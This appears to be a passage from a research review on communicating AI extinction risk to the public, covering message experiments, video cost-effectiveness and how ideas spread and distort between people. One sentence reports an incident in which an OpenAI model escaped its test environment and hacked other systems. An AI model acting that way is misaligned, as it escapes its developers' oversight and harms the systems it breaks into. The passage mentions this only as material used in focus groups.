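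These experiments missed anyone who changed their mind after hearing about the message from a friend. Nearly all measured which side people took, but few measured salience, meaning how important people thought the issue was. So apart from the news experiment, they provide little evidence on how to raise it, which may be the bigger problem for AI campaigners.

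## What tests of AI risk messages have found, and what reach costs

Researchers have run far fewer experiments on warnings about AI than on election advertising, and most of the AI experiments have been small. In some, researchers measure whether a message makes people take the risk more seriously, and in others, whether people would do anything about it. Warnings about extinction seem to raise people's estimates of the risk, at least for a few minutes. But when people choose which message would make them act, they choose the one about extinction least often.

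### Effects on belief

In the largest test, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain in the first half of 2024. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read five about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or five about AI's benefits, and a comparison group read none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in tone.

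Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing a catastrophe. On a five-point scale, the extinction headlines raised the average by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, where the rise was 0.31 points, only half as large relative to the length of the scale. This smaller rise could have been due to chance once the researchers allowed for the number of effects they were testing.

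Hoes and Gilardi mainly wanted to test the common complaint that extinction warnings distract people from the harm AI already does. Even after reading such warnings, people thought present harms were more likely than extinction. In the first experiment, these readers rated AI as slightly more capable of causing present harms. In the second, they thought those harms would matter less, by 0.42 points out of ten, a borderline statistically significant result. The third and largest experiment didn't confirm either change, so there is no consistent sign that the headlines distracted readers. Some critics worry more about where research money and official attention go, which a survey of readers can't measure.

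Other researchers have asked the same people to estimate the risk before and after seeing a message. In 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that wants the public to know about such risks, ran ten surveys of 50 people each in the United States and the Netherlands. Participants in each survey saw one news article or video. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, and videos had more effect than articles.

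Those surveys had no comparison group, so some of the rise may have come from people giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The Observatory also didn't check whether the higher estimates lasted.

A later poll suggests that the lack of a comparison matters a lot. In AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, participants estimated how likely advanced AI was to wipe out or disempower humanity, read one of eleven short arguments, and estimated again. One argument was a decoy, which said only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. The real arguments raised the average estimate by just 1.3 percentage points. Across the whole poll, 20% of participants raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% didn't change it. The decoy raised estimates more than two of the real arguments did, and participants rated it the third most compelling of the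 eleven.

The argument that experts are worried, which campaigners use constantly, did worst. A commenter plausibly suggested that the experts may have sounded reassuring, because participants were told that experts put the chance of extinction at around 5%, while their own estimates had averaged 24% beforehand. If so, campaigners could still say that leading scientists are worried but should be careful about quoting their numbers.

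In an earlier round of the same poll, AI Impacts had listed counterarguments under each argument. Of 40 people, 21 then lowered their estimate and seven raised it. The sample was very small, and the group itself describes its polling as "small and scrappy". But AI companies are likely to supply counterarguments, so a message tested without any may look stronger than it will prove in public.

The most encouraging results come from the study with the weakest design, Wilson's *Effective AI Outreach*. Wilson gave 100 people, 20 of them friends and relatives, one of four short texts about AI risk. They spent about three minutes on the whole survey, and 79% said the text had made them more concerned. However, Wilson asked people whether the text had changed their view instead of measuring their view before and after. The answer options included three degrees of "more concerned" and only one of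 "less concerned", which may have led people to report more concern. A story about humans gradually losing control scored highest, but with 25 readers per text, the differences could easily be due to chance.

### Newcomers and experts

These messages took a few minutes. The closest thing to a test of deep engagement on AI risk is a roughly hour-long event at Harvard in March 2026. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) describes a 13-minute talk by Soares, a 35-minute conversation in which Kestin, a Harvard physicist, put counterarguments to him, and then audience questions. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed matching surveys before and after.

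The survey asked how likely AI was to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The average answer rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people didn't change their answer, but 29 raised it and six lowered it. The people who knew least beforehand changed their answers the most.

| Familiarity with the arguments before the event | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
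|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

(One more person had heard nothing about the subject.) Kestin and Soares also report that the median rose from 50% to 70%, which looks much larger than the six-point rise in the average. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, so the median could only move in big steps.

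This audience was unusual. Before Soares spoke, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. The study had no comparison group and didn't survey the audience again later. Soares, the speaker, also co-wrote the study, so some people may have felt some pressure to agree with him, although the survey was anonymous.

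The pattern in the table, where the change shrank as familiarity grew, is more informative than the average. A general wish to please the speaker wouldn't easily explain it. More likely, newcomers were hearing many of the arguments for the first time. That would favour holding long events for newcomers, but campaigners usually find it easier to fill a hall with people who already know the subject.

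Experts may be much harder to persuade. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI specialists, mostly academics, and randomly assigned each of them one of four short texts. Three were warnings: an excerpt by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, an essay by the technologist Bill Joy and a vivid scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was an ordinary news story about preventing misuse of AI. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the vivid scenario raised it about as much as the news story did.

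Only 87 people reached the questions after the reading, or about 22 per text. With groups that small, Field would probably have detected only a large effect. The survey suggests one reason a short text might fail. Although 77% of these specialists agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 63% knew little or nothing about instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation. Specialists who knew the idea were somewhat less likely to call the risks overstated. Field takes this as a sign that teaching the concepts would reduce scepticism. An equally plausible explanation is that people who already worry about AI read more about it.

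### Which messages make people willing to act

People can believe a warning and still do nothing, so the Seismic Foundation tested motivation directly. Its study, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), began with a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. AI ranked low among the problems people considered important. When asked specifically about AI, 57% of respondents were concerned about its effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. Among parents, 69% worried that their child might develop a romantic relationship with an AI.

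Those figures don't show that extinction is a bad subject for a campaign. Trippenbach and colleagues note that in several polls, including their own, about 60% of people were also concerned about losing control of AI. They had to make respondents choose between worries to find out which one would motivate people most.

In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions. For each question, they saw four of the messages and picked the ones most and least likely to make them do something, such as sign a petition or contact a representative. Each person saw each message about three times, alongside different messages. The method stops people from calling everything important, as they often do when they rate messages one by one.

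Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by messages about children. Weapons of mass destruction scored in the middle, and inequality and mental health scored poorly. Extinction scored lowest overall and was the worst or second-worst theme in most groups, though it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

The ranking is good evidence that extinction is a weak opening for a petition aimed at the general public, but it doesn't show how large the differences between messages are. If an extinction message would get 2% of people to sign, a jobs message would rank above it whether it got 3% or 30%. Participants also didn't have to sign anything. In Seismic's focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely thought of political action as the answer, and often saw retraining as their own responsibility. Some of those who picked the jobs messages may therefore have been saying what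 worried them most rather than what would get them to sign.

Three messages are also too few to represent a whole theme. The mental health theme scored badly largely because of one line, in which the speaker said AI was a good therapist until it made them doubt what was real. Without that line, the theme's average would have been about zero, neither liked nor disliked. A better-written extinction message might also have scored higher, though it would have needed a large improvement to match the more popular themes.

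Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports a 2023 survey that asked Americans about the Center for AI Safety's statement and had those who disagreed explain why. The most common reason, given by 36% of them, was that other problems mattered more. Another 23.4% didn't believe AI would cause extinction, and 21.6% said it wasn't a threat yet. Many objected to the statement's comparison of AI with nuclear war, so they might have accepted a warning that left it out. Others thought that AI would always do as its programmers intended, or couldn't do harm without a body. Campaigners have answers to those objections, but they take more space than a poster allows.

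Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that campaigns should start with jobs and children, then argue for general rules, such as safety tests before release, that would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. Their test supports only the first step. They admit that lawmakers might respond only with age limits on chatbots, much as Leicht predicts.

Campaigners may be able to start with familiar worries and still mention catastrophe. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August 2026 where conservative and liberal men and women turned a dial to rate messages as they heard them. A case for safety rules worked with all four groups when it began with current problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children. It then moved to a recent incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked others,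 and only afterwards to future catastrophe. The incident probably helps because it shows that loss of control has already happened on a small scale. To show that the order matters, though, Engagious would need to test the same points in a different order on similar groups, with more people than a focus group holds.

The best tone may depend on what a campaign wants people to do. Roniger, then a master's student at Oxford, tested frightening, hopeful and mixed messages about AI risk on 1,200 Americans. The frightening message raised people's sense of danger most and had the clearest effect on support for a six-month pause. The hopeful message raised support for regulation most, apparently because it persuaded people that regulation could work. Roniger thought the study too limited for firm recommendations, but the result makes sense, since people who are frightened and see no remedy have little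 reason to write to a lawmaker.

Support for regulation may be what campaigners least need to build. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) paired each policy with its strongest objection and included several questions in more than one form. American voters preferred required safeguards to either no regulation or a ban, and support for oversight held up under every framing. Campaigners probably have more need of messages that get existing supporters to act.

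There is little evidence on whether messages about AI risk lead people to act. Hoes and Gilardi included a petition in their first experiment, but their article focuses on beliefs and doesn't report the petition results. The most useful next test would be to send different messages to randomly chosen people and count how many sign a real petition or contact a representative.

### Putting a price on attention

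Donors can't wait for perfect experiments before deciding which campaigns to fund. Manifund, a platform that funds AI safety videos among other projects, published an attempt to compare video makers by what they achieve per dollar. Abramovitch, in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, proposes a unit called the quality-adjusted viewer minute:

quality-adjusted viewer minutes = views × video length × share watched × audience × fidelity × alignment

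The first three terms give the total time people spent watching. The other three are scores that Abramovitch assigns by judgement:

- Audience is how influential the viewers are. An average person counts as 1, and most audiences score between 1 and 10. An audience consisting only of the American president might score a billion.
- Fidelity is how well the video gets its message across and how important that message is, which is broader than Vaughan's meaning of the word. The standard is an average video by Robert Miles, one of the first people to explain AI safety on YouTube. If you would swap two minutes of another video for one of Miles's, the other video scores 0.5.
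- Alignment is how close the message is to the one the donor wants to spread. It runs from 1 to −1, so a video that argues for the opposite counts against its maker.

Suppose 300,000 people start a ten-minute video and watch a third of it on average, for a total of a million viewer minutes. An audience score of 4 and scores of 0.5 for fidelity and alignment multiply to 1, so the adjusted total is also a million. If the video cost $10,000, the result is 100 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. A donor could easily justify doubling all three scores, which would raise the result for the same video to 800.

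Abramovitch found that good AI safety channels produced about 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. He subtracted advertising and sponsorship income from each channel's costs. Channels with such income did best, as did well-made videos of five to 30 minutes. Long podcasts and very short clips did worse.

Abramovitch calculated that paying people the average global wage to watch would buy about ten minutes per dollar, and promoting a video through YouTube's advertising would buy about eight. A Super Bowl advertisement would also buy about eight, or 24 after tripling the figure because the viewers are American. These comparisons favor the channels, because their totals include quality scores and the wage and YouTube advertising figures do not. He gave Miles's audience a score of 12, which would turn the eight minutes from YouTube advertising into 96. The advertising figures also leave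 out production costs, which biases the comparison the other way.

The cost and viewing figures in these estimates can be badly wrong, apart from any dispute about quality. Michaël Trazzi, who makes podcasts and short videos about AI safety, told Abramovitch that the figures for his short clips were out by an order of magnitude. The analysis also put their cost at $24,000, when he had received $8,000. His corrections raised his score from 18 per dollar, far below the good channels, to 389, above them. The lower cost explains a threefold rise, so the new viewing figures must explain the remaining sevenfold.

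Trazzi found other errors. The analysis listed 17 million views for the Future of Life Institute's podcast, but that was the total for the institute's whole channel, and the podcast had about one million. Where better data was lacking, the analysis also used 33% as the share of each video that viewers watched, but the figure for Trazzi's most popular podcasts was about 12%. Trazzi gains from a higher score, but most of these points are easy to check. Abramovitch asked readers to send corrections and said the results shouldn't cause large shifts in funding.

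### Minutes or actions?

Trazzi's more basic objection is that watch time is the wrong measure. In *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos*, he points out that Abramovitch defends it by saying longer videos are more likely to lead to protests, career changes and letters to the government. If those are the aim, Trazzi argues, donors should count them directly.

Trazzi's example is a May 2025 video by Siliconversations, a little-known YouTube channel. The whole video urged people to email their representatives with ControlAI's tool. It had at most 80,000 views and led to more than 2,000 emails, or at least one for every 40 views. A more polished video that ControlAI made with the channel Rational Animations got 1.4 million views but, from what people at both organisations told Trazzi, produced far fewer emails. He would therefore measure successful requests per view instead of watch time.

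Another critic, Michael Dickens, suspects that the hundredth minute one person watches matters far less than the first. Abramovitch replied that nobody changes their life because of a video shorter than a minute. Both could be right if a viewer needs several minutes to follow an argument but gains little from hearing it again. Trazzi adds that people who watch AI safety videos tend to subscribe to all the channels, so five videos on the same subject may reach mostly the same people.

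Counting actions would correct the measure's worst fault, which is that a video can score well without affecting what anyone does. But it would favour videos for people who are already convinced, since they are the most likely to send an email. A video that first interests someone in the subject may get no credit if that person changes career three years later. Trazzi accepts this, and suggests comparing videos only with others that share their purpose. That is fairer to their makers, but it doesn't help a donor choosing between a video and a team of canvassers.

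### The cost of a lasting change of opinion

To compare a video with conversations, a donor needs a unit that applies to both. One possibility is the cost of keeping one person's opinion changed for one month:

cost per person-month = cost ÷ (people reached × share changed × months it lasts)

Suppose a campaign has $100,000 and can spend it on either a video or deep canvassing.

| | Video | Doorstep conversations | Where the assumption comes from |
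|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | $100,000 | $100,000 | 80,000 Hours spent about $126,000 on one video, according to Abramovitch |
| People reached | 1,000,000 | 2,000 | Invented; conversations cost $50 each |
| Share changed | 1% | 5% | Slightly above the average effect of an election advertisement on voting intentions; close to the best policy result for deep canvassing |
| Months it lasts | 0.25 | 6 | Television advertising for a governor had no effect a week later; researchers followed deep canvassing for up to six months |
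| Person-months | 2,500 | 600 | |
| **Cost per person-month** | **$40** | **$167** | |

On these assumptions, the video is about four times better value. A conversation is five times as likely as the video to change someone's mind, and the change lasts 24 times as long, but the video reaches 500 times as many people.

Changing one assumption at a time shows how secure that result is.

| Assumption changed | Video | Conversations | Better value |
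|---|---|---|---|
| Video reaches 500,000 to 2,000,000 people | $80 to $20 | $167 | Video |
| Video changes 0.5% to 2% of viewers | $80 to $20 | $167 | Video |
| Conversations cost $100 to $25 each | $40 | $333 to $83 | Video |
| Conversations change 2.5% to 10% of people | $40 | $333 to $83 | Video |
| Conversations work for 3 to 12 months | $40 | $333 to $83 | Video |
| **Video works for one day to one month** | **$300 to $10** | **$167** | **Either** |

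The result depends on how long the video's effect lasts. If it lasts less than about two days, the conversations are better value. The range in the last row is much wider than the others because effects on other subjects have lasted from about a day (issue advertisements) to at least a month (newspaper opinion articles). None of the tests of AI risk messages described above measured how long an effect lasted.

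The result would also reverse if fewer than about one in 400 viewers changed their minds. That is possible, since most of Kalla and Broockman's advertisements had little effect. The experiments on AI warnings suggest it is less likely for a video about AI risk, if people watch it.

Conversations may also have less of an advantage than the example assumes. Petrova (2026), in *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion*, reports research finding that in-depth conversations with a chatbot persuaded people no better than a single basic argument. Hackenburg and colleagues did find a 41% advantage, but that is still much smaller than the fivefold difference assumed here. Doorstep conversations might still do better than chatbots, because a person at the door is harder to ignore.

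The formula also gives everyone equal weight. If the 2,000 people in conversations were each more than about four times as influential as the average viewer, the conversations would be better value on the original assumptions. Lawmakers, their staff and senior engineers at AI companies would surely be that influential, so the video's advantage applies only to campaigns aimed at the general public.

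A campaign could measure how long its video's effect lasts by running a randomised test and surveying everyone again a month later. Wilson paid about $1.57 for each person recruited online to a three-minute survey. To measure a one-point change to within a point either way, researchers would need roughly 18,000 people in each group, which at that price would cost about $58,000 for each round of questions. Researchers could use fewer people if they asked for answers on a scale and recorded everyone's opinion beforehand. The test would still be expensive next to a $100,000 video, so it makes most sense for a donor who plans to pay for many videos.

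## How ideas spread and change between people

People who see a campaign's video or talk to its canvassers may tell their friends, and this could change which strategy is better value. In the $100,000 example, conversations cost $167 for each person-month of changed opinion, while the video cost $40. If each person the canvassers persuaded went on to persuade five friends for just as long, and the video's viewers told nobody, conversations would cost about $28 per person-month. But friends may pass on something quite different from what the campaign said, as Vaughan's fidelity model predicts.

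### Opinion leaders and early adopters

While studying the American presidential election of 1940, the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld and his colleagues unexpectedly found that other people had influenced voters more than the mass media had. They proposed a two-step flow, in which ideas pass from radio and newspapers to "opinion leaders", and from them to people who pay less attention to the news. Lazarsfeld and Elihu Katz developed the idea in a 1955 book about who influenced women in Decatur, Illinois, on shopping, fashion, public affairs and films. Most opinion leaders were ordinary people whose friends trusted them on a particular subject.

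In *The Two-Step Flow of Communication* (1957), Katz reviewed the later research and concluded that it largely supported the hypothesis, with refinements. For example, opinion leaders followed the media more than other people did but were influenced mainly by people they knew, so ideas often pass through more than two steps.

If this is right, an advertisement can work even if it persuades only the viewers whom others consult. But opinion leaders have to answer their friends' questions, and a thirty-second film won't prepare them for that. Campaigners therefore have a reason to offer books and courses to people such as teachers, union representatives and whoever in the family understands computers. These people are hard to find because no list of them exists. Online video creators are easier to find, and they combine both steps because many viewers trust them somewhat as they would a friend.

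Everett Rogers's 1962 book *Diffusion of Innovations* classifies people by how soon they take up something new. The first 2.5% are innovators, the next 13.5% are early adopters, the next 34% are the early majority, the next 34% are the late majority, and the last 16% are laggards. In Rogers's account, innovators are often too unusual for others to copy, while early adopters have the respect of their neighbours. On this view, a local doctor who became worried about superintelligence last year might be better at persuading a town than people who have worried about it for twenty years.

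Rogers got the percentages by dividing a bell curve at fixed points, so they don't show that an idea takes off once 16% of people accept it. Much of his evidence also came from products and farming methods, which people could try for themselves. He thought innovations spread faster when people can test them and see the results. Nobody can test whether a halt to AI development prevents extinction, and if it did, the success wouldn't be visible.

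### Ideas that need more than one contact

Some ideas spread to almost anyone who hears them once. Centola (2010), in *The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment*, calls this simple contagion and gives disease and information as examples. In a complex contagion, people usually need contact with several adopters before they adopt an idea or behaviour themselves. Centola expects this especially when a behaviour involves sacrifice, is difficult or goes against what people around them normally do. News that scientists have signed a statement about AI probably spreads by simple contagion, whereas joining a protest or telling colleagues that AI could kill everyone probably requires reinforcement from several people.

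A small example shows why the difference matters. Eight people, A to H, sit in order around a table, and each is friends with four of the others. In the clustered group, everyone is friends with the people one and two seats away on either side, which means many of a person's friends are also friends with each other. In the scattered group, everyone is friends with the people one and three seats away on either side, and none of a person's friends are friends with each other. A and B, who are friends in both groups, hold an idea at the start. In each round, anyone with enough friends who hold the idea adopts it.

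| | Clustered group | Scattered group |
|---|---|---|
| **Idea that needs one contact** | Reaches everyone in two rounds | Reaches everyone in one round |
| **Idea that needs two contacts** | Reaches everyone in three rounds | Never gets beyond A and B |

In the scattered group, D, F and H are friends with A, while C, E and G are friends with B, so each has only one friend who holds the idea. One is enough for a piece of news, but an idea that needs two contacts doesn't spread beyond A and B. In the clustered group, C and H are friends with both A and B, so they adopt the idea in the first round. D and G then have two friends who hold it and adopt it too, followed by E and F.

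The choice of starters also matters. If A and C started instead, even the idea that needs two contacts would reach the whole scattered group, because A and C have the same four friends. But in a country of millions, two people picked at random seldom have any friends in common. An advertisement that persuades one person in each of a thousand towns may leave them all without support, whereas a thousand converts in one town or profession could reinforce each other.

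Centola tested this with 1,528 people recruited from health websites. Each joined an online community under an invented name and had six or eight "health buddies", whom they couldn't contact directly. Centola built six pairs of networks, with 98 to 144 people in each network. The two networks in a pair were the same size and had the same number of buddies per person, but one was clustered and the other random. In each network, one starting member invited their buddies to register for a health forum open only to participants. Whenever someone registered, their buddies received an email about it.

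After three weeks, an average of 54% of people in the clustered networks had registered, compared with 38% in the random ones. Registration also spread more than four times as fast in the clustered networks. People were significantly more likely to register after a second invitation than after one alone, and a third made them slightly more likely still.

Fewer than 15% of those who registered after one invitation came back to the forum, compared with more than 30% after two and 40% after three. This suggests that being invited by several people also makes someone more committed. But members supplied most of the forum's content, so people who joined after a second or third invitation may have come back because they found more to read.

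Registering for a forum is much easier than changing a political belief. Centola expects social support to matter even more for difficult behaviours, which seems reasonable for joining a protest, but his experiment didn't test it. Participants also received only encouragement, whereas somebody who hears about extinction risk from two friends may have three others who think it is nonsense. The emails went out automatically, so the experiment couldn't show whether people would have chosen to mention the forum to anyone.

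### Committed minorities

Campaigners who can't persuade a majority may hope that a smaller group will be enough if its members never give way. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, tested how large such a group has to be. They put 194 people into ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the members of a group paired off at random, saw a picture of a face and typed a name for it. Partners earned money if they typed the same name and lost money if they didn't. Every group soon settled on one name.

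The researchers then added people secretly instructed to keep using a different name. In the five groups where this minority made up less than 25%, on average only 6% of the other members were using the new name at the end. In the five where it made up between 25% and 31%, most of the others switched, and in some groups all of them did. In one pair of groups, the minority that succeeded had just one more person than the one that failed.

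Centola and colleagues warn that the 25% tipping point isn't universal. In their mathematical model, it rises when people remember more of their past encounters, and rises slightly when they are attached to the old convention. Earlier researchers had proposed figures from 10% to 40%.

A more serious problem is that political beliefs work differently from names for a face. The participants had no reason to prefer one name to another, and they lost money whenever they failed to match their partner. Voters can disagree with most of their neighbours about AI for years with few consequences. The minority in the experiment also had no equally stubborn opponents, whereas AI campaigners do. Well over a quarter of American adults are very concerned that AI could threaten human survival, but few of them are committed in the way the experiment required.

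The result is more likely to apply where people mainly want to avoid standing out. Some lawmakers may privately worry about extinction but not mention it because their colleagues don't. If enough of them spoke up, the rest might feel safe joining in, which is roughly what ControlAI hopes for when it asks signatories to speak publicly. Nobody knows what share would be enough. *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* identifies a lack of experimental data as a major obstacle to predicting such changes. It reports a large laboratory test in which people's preferences changed gradually. That is closer to politics than a game where nobody cares which name wins.

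### Broadcasts and long chains online

A video can become popular because each viewer passes it to a few friends, who pass it to a few more, which is how people often imagine something "going viral". It can also become popular because one account with a huge following posts it. To tell these apart, Goel, Anderson and colleagues traced about a billion cascades on Twitter between July 2011 and June 2012 in *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion* (2015). A cascade is one person's post of a news story, video, picture or petition, together with all the reposts that follow from it.

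They measured each cascade's "structural virality", which is the average number of steps between any two people in it:

structural virality = total distance between all pairs of people ÷ number of pairs

If 100 people repost something directly from one account, the average distance between two people is just under 2 steps, because almost every pair is connected through that account. If the same 101 people form a line, each reposting from the one before, the average is 34.

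Large cascades took almost every form, from a single broadcast to many generations of sharing. But structural virality was usually low regardless of cascade size, so Goel and colleagues concluded that popularity depends largely on the size of the biggest broadcast. *A Survey of Information Cascade Analysis* (2020) found a similar pattern on the Chinese network Weibo. For cascades of fewer than 3,000 people, median structural virality rose only from 1.97 to 2.26 as the cascades grew, and broadcasts dominated the very largest cascades.

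Most posts hardly spread. Goldstein, Watts and Goel (2012) studied seven kinds of online sharing in *The Structure of Online Diffusion Networks* and found that more than 99% of cascades ended within one generation. In the Twitter data, only about one post in a thousand became even moderately popular, and closer to one in a million went viral. A campaign that needs its video to go viral is therefore relying on a very unlikely event.

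Sharing can still add to a broadcast's audience. Suppose every five viewers of a video bring in one more. If a popular channel shows it to 100,000 people, they bring in 20,000 more, who bring in 4,000, and so on, for a total of 125,000. If the campaign shows it to 100 people, the total is 125. Sharing adds a quarter in both cases, so the difference between the totals comes from the size of the first audience. This helps explain why ControlAI's sponsored videos on established channels got far more views than its own channel did.

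The effects of a broadcast can also be mistaken for word of mouth. When researchers plot the number of people who have adopted something over time, they often get an S-shaped curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off. Goel and colleagues point out that advertising and news coverage can produce this curve, though many have taken it as evidence that people were copying each other. A mailing list that grows this way therefore doesn't show that a campaign's supporters are recruiting their friends.

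These results are compatible with Centola's. Reposting a link takes a second, and people will usually do it after seeing the link from just one contact, so a broadcast can spread it widely. But people who see it won't necessarily change their minds or join a group. A campaign might use broadcasts to make people aware of a risk and local groups to help them act on it. Word of mouth may also reach people broadcasts miss. *Innovation adoption* (2021) cites research by Liang suggesting that content passed from person to person is more likely to cross political lines than content from a single broadcast. That would help campaigners who want AI risk to remain an issue for both parties.

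Twitter in 2011 and 2012 is an imperfect guide to how ideas spread in 2026, because many platforms now use algorithms to show people videos from accounts they don't follow. The researchers also couldn't observe offline conversations, such as someone describing a post to a friend over dinner.

### What retelling does to a warning

Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015) studied spoken retelling in *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*. They chose triclosan, an antibacterial chemical whose safety was in dispute and which participants knew almost nothing about. The first person in each of 15 chains spent 18 minutes reading six articles about its benefits and harms, then discussed it with a second person for as long as they liked. The second person discussed it with a third, and so on, with up to ten people in each chain. The researchers recorded the conversations and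 tracked 61 pieces of information.

Most of the information was lost as people passed it along. In a typical chain, the first person mentioned 30 pieces of information, the second passed on 13, and only three reached the end, all distorted. People along the way added seven new pieces, two of which reached the end. The chains also became less alike. At the start, about half of what one chain mentioned was missing from another, and by the tenth person 87% was missing. One chain ended up focusing on breast-feeding and another on Greenpeace protests.

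People passed on alarming statements more reliably than reassuring ones. Curves fitted to the data imply that by the tenth person, the number of negative statements had fallen to about 24% of its original level and the number of positive ones to about 11%. Negative statements became more common relative to positive ones, but people passed on fewer of both.

Listeners also moved towards the view they heard. Moussaïd and colleagues describe this with a simple equation, in which 0 means not dangerous at all and 1 means extremely dangerous:

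new view = old view + 0.45 × (message − old view)

The message's value is its negative statements as a share of its positive and negative statements combined. Someone who starts at 0.3 and hears a message that is 80% negative moves to 0.3 + 0.45 × (0.8 − 0.3), or about 0.53. The true effect may be smaller, because the researchers had to estimate people's starting views of triclosan from their attitudes to chemicals in food and cosmetics. Errors in those estimates would make people look more open to influence than they were.

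Speakers also tended to adjust the message to fit their own opinion, although the link was fairly weak. In simulations of longer chains, these small adjustments added up. After 50 retellings, most messages had become strongly alarming or strongly reassuring, depending mainly on the group's initial opinion. If this applies to AI, word of mouth would make a balanced account more frightening among people who already distrust the technology and more comforting among people who think the fears are silly, so campaigners couldn't count on it to make a warning stronger.

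Reassurance sometimes spreads more easily than alarm. *Collective communication and behaviour in response to uncertain ‘Danger’ in network experiments* describes a game in which participants could tell their neighbours that they were safe or in danger, while an informant could send an accurate alert. False reassurances spread faster than true warnings. *Individual and collective learning in groups facing danger* describes a similar game. When a disaster was coming, false reassurances spread further than true warnings in the first round, but true warnings spread further in later rounds. People facing extinction could not learn from repeated rounds as these players could.

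### Whether writing or recording helps

Written messages still get distorted when people rewrite them for others. In *Bad News Has Wings*, Jagiello and Hills (2018) ran 14 chains, seven about nuclear energy and seven about food additives, in which each person read a message and wrote a new one for the next. The first person in each chain read four articles containing 21 positive and 21 negative statements. At each step, people dropped more than a third of the statements and distorted more than 40%. Messages about nuclear energy became more negative as they were passed on, while those about food additives showed no clear trend. Extinction risk has more in common with nuclear accidents than with food additives, since it is also catastrophic and outside people's control.

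Each chain split into two branches at the sixth person. On one branch, the sixth person received only the fifth person's message, and on the other, they also received the original articles. The articles reduced the share of distorted statements from 61% to 20% but didn't significantly reduce how negative the message was. With only seven chains on each subject, the researchers could have missed a moderate effect. Still, the result suggests that a link to the original helps people get the facts right without necessarily changing their existing impression. People who knew more about the subject beforehand changed their minds less.

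Graeber, Noy and Roth (2025), in *The Transmission of Reliable and Unreliable Information*, measured how a single retelling affects information about a claim's reliability. They had people listen to a one-minute economic forecast and record a voice message passing it on. The forecasts predicted either a rise or a fall, and the speaker was either confident with good evidence or hesitant with poor evidence. The researchers paid people according to how faithfully their message conveyed the original. More than 5,000 people took part across the experiments.

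New listeners then heard either the originals or the retellings. Whether a forecast predicted a rise or a fall affected listeners' beliefs about a third less when they heard a retelling. The gap between how reliable they judged strong and weak forecasts to be shrank by 91%. Well-supported forecasts seemed weaker and poorly supported ones seemed stronger, so listeners could hardly tell them apart. In a 2026 version of the paper, Graeber and colleagues say more cautiously that retelling loses more than twice as much information about reliability as about the claim itself.

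Even among the longest tenth of the retellings, which were about as long as the originals, fewer than 30% mentioned reliability. People could describe it accurately when asked and considered it as important as the forecast, but it didn't come to mind while they were talking. When the researchers put a reminder on the screen to mention both, people passed on the information about reliability as well as they did the forecast.

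Caveats also get lost when elites pass information to each other. Graeber and colleagues cite a review of the 2002 American intelligence report on Iraq's weapons. The review found that several qualifications disappeared when officials condensed the report into an executive summary. People also treated the conclusions as more certain as the draft went up the chain of command. A campaigner who spends an hour explaining AI risk to a lawmaker's adviser should therefore expect the lawmaker to hear a short version with few of the caveats.

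People can avoid most of these losses by forwarding the original article or video. Broadcasts also help because most of the audience gets the message directly from its source. But a viewer who describes the video to a friend may still leave out much of it, since the triclosan chains lost information fastest in the first few conversations.

How much this matters depends on what a campaign needs people to pass on. If it wants the public to demand that AI companies slow down, a general sense of danger may be enough, and that survived retelling better than the facts did. If it wants people to support a particular safety test, the message needs details that may not survive two conversations. Campaigners could also make uncertainty harder to drop by including it in the claim itself. The disagreement is harder to leave out of "Scientists disagree about whether AI could kill everyone" than out of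 "AI could kill everyone" followed by a paragraph on who disagrees. None of these chain experiments used a message about AI, so a campaign would have to test that wording before relying on it.

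## Public pressure or expert access: what has changed policy

A general sense of danger can spread widely without changing any law. Campaigners disagree about whether officials act because voters press them or because experts they trust persuade them. Researchers have tried to find out by comparing polls with laws and by measuring what happens after protests. Evidence from earlier disputes over nuclear weapons, genetic engineering and genetically modified (GM) crops is harder to interpret, because campaigners, experts and unplanned events all influenced governments at the same time.

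### Whose opinions governments follow

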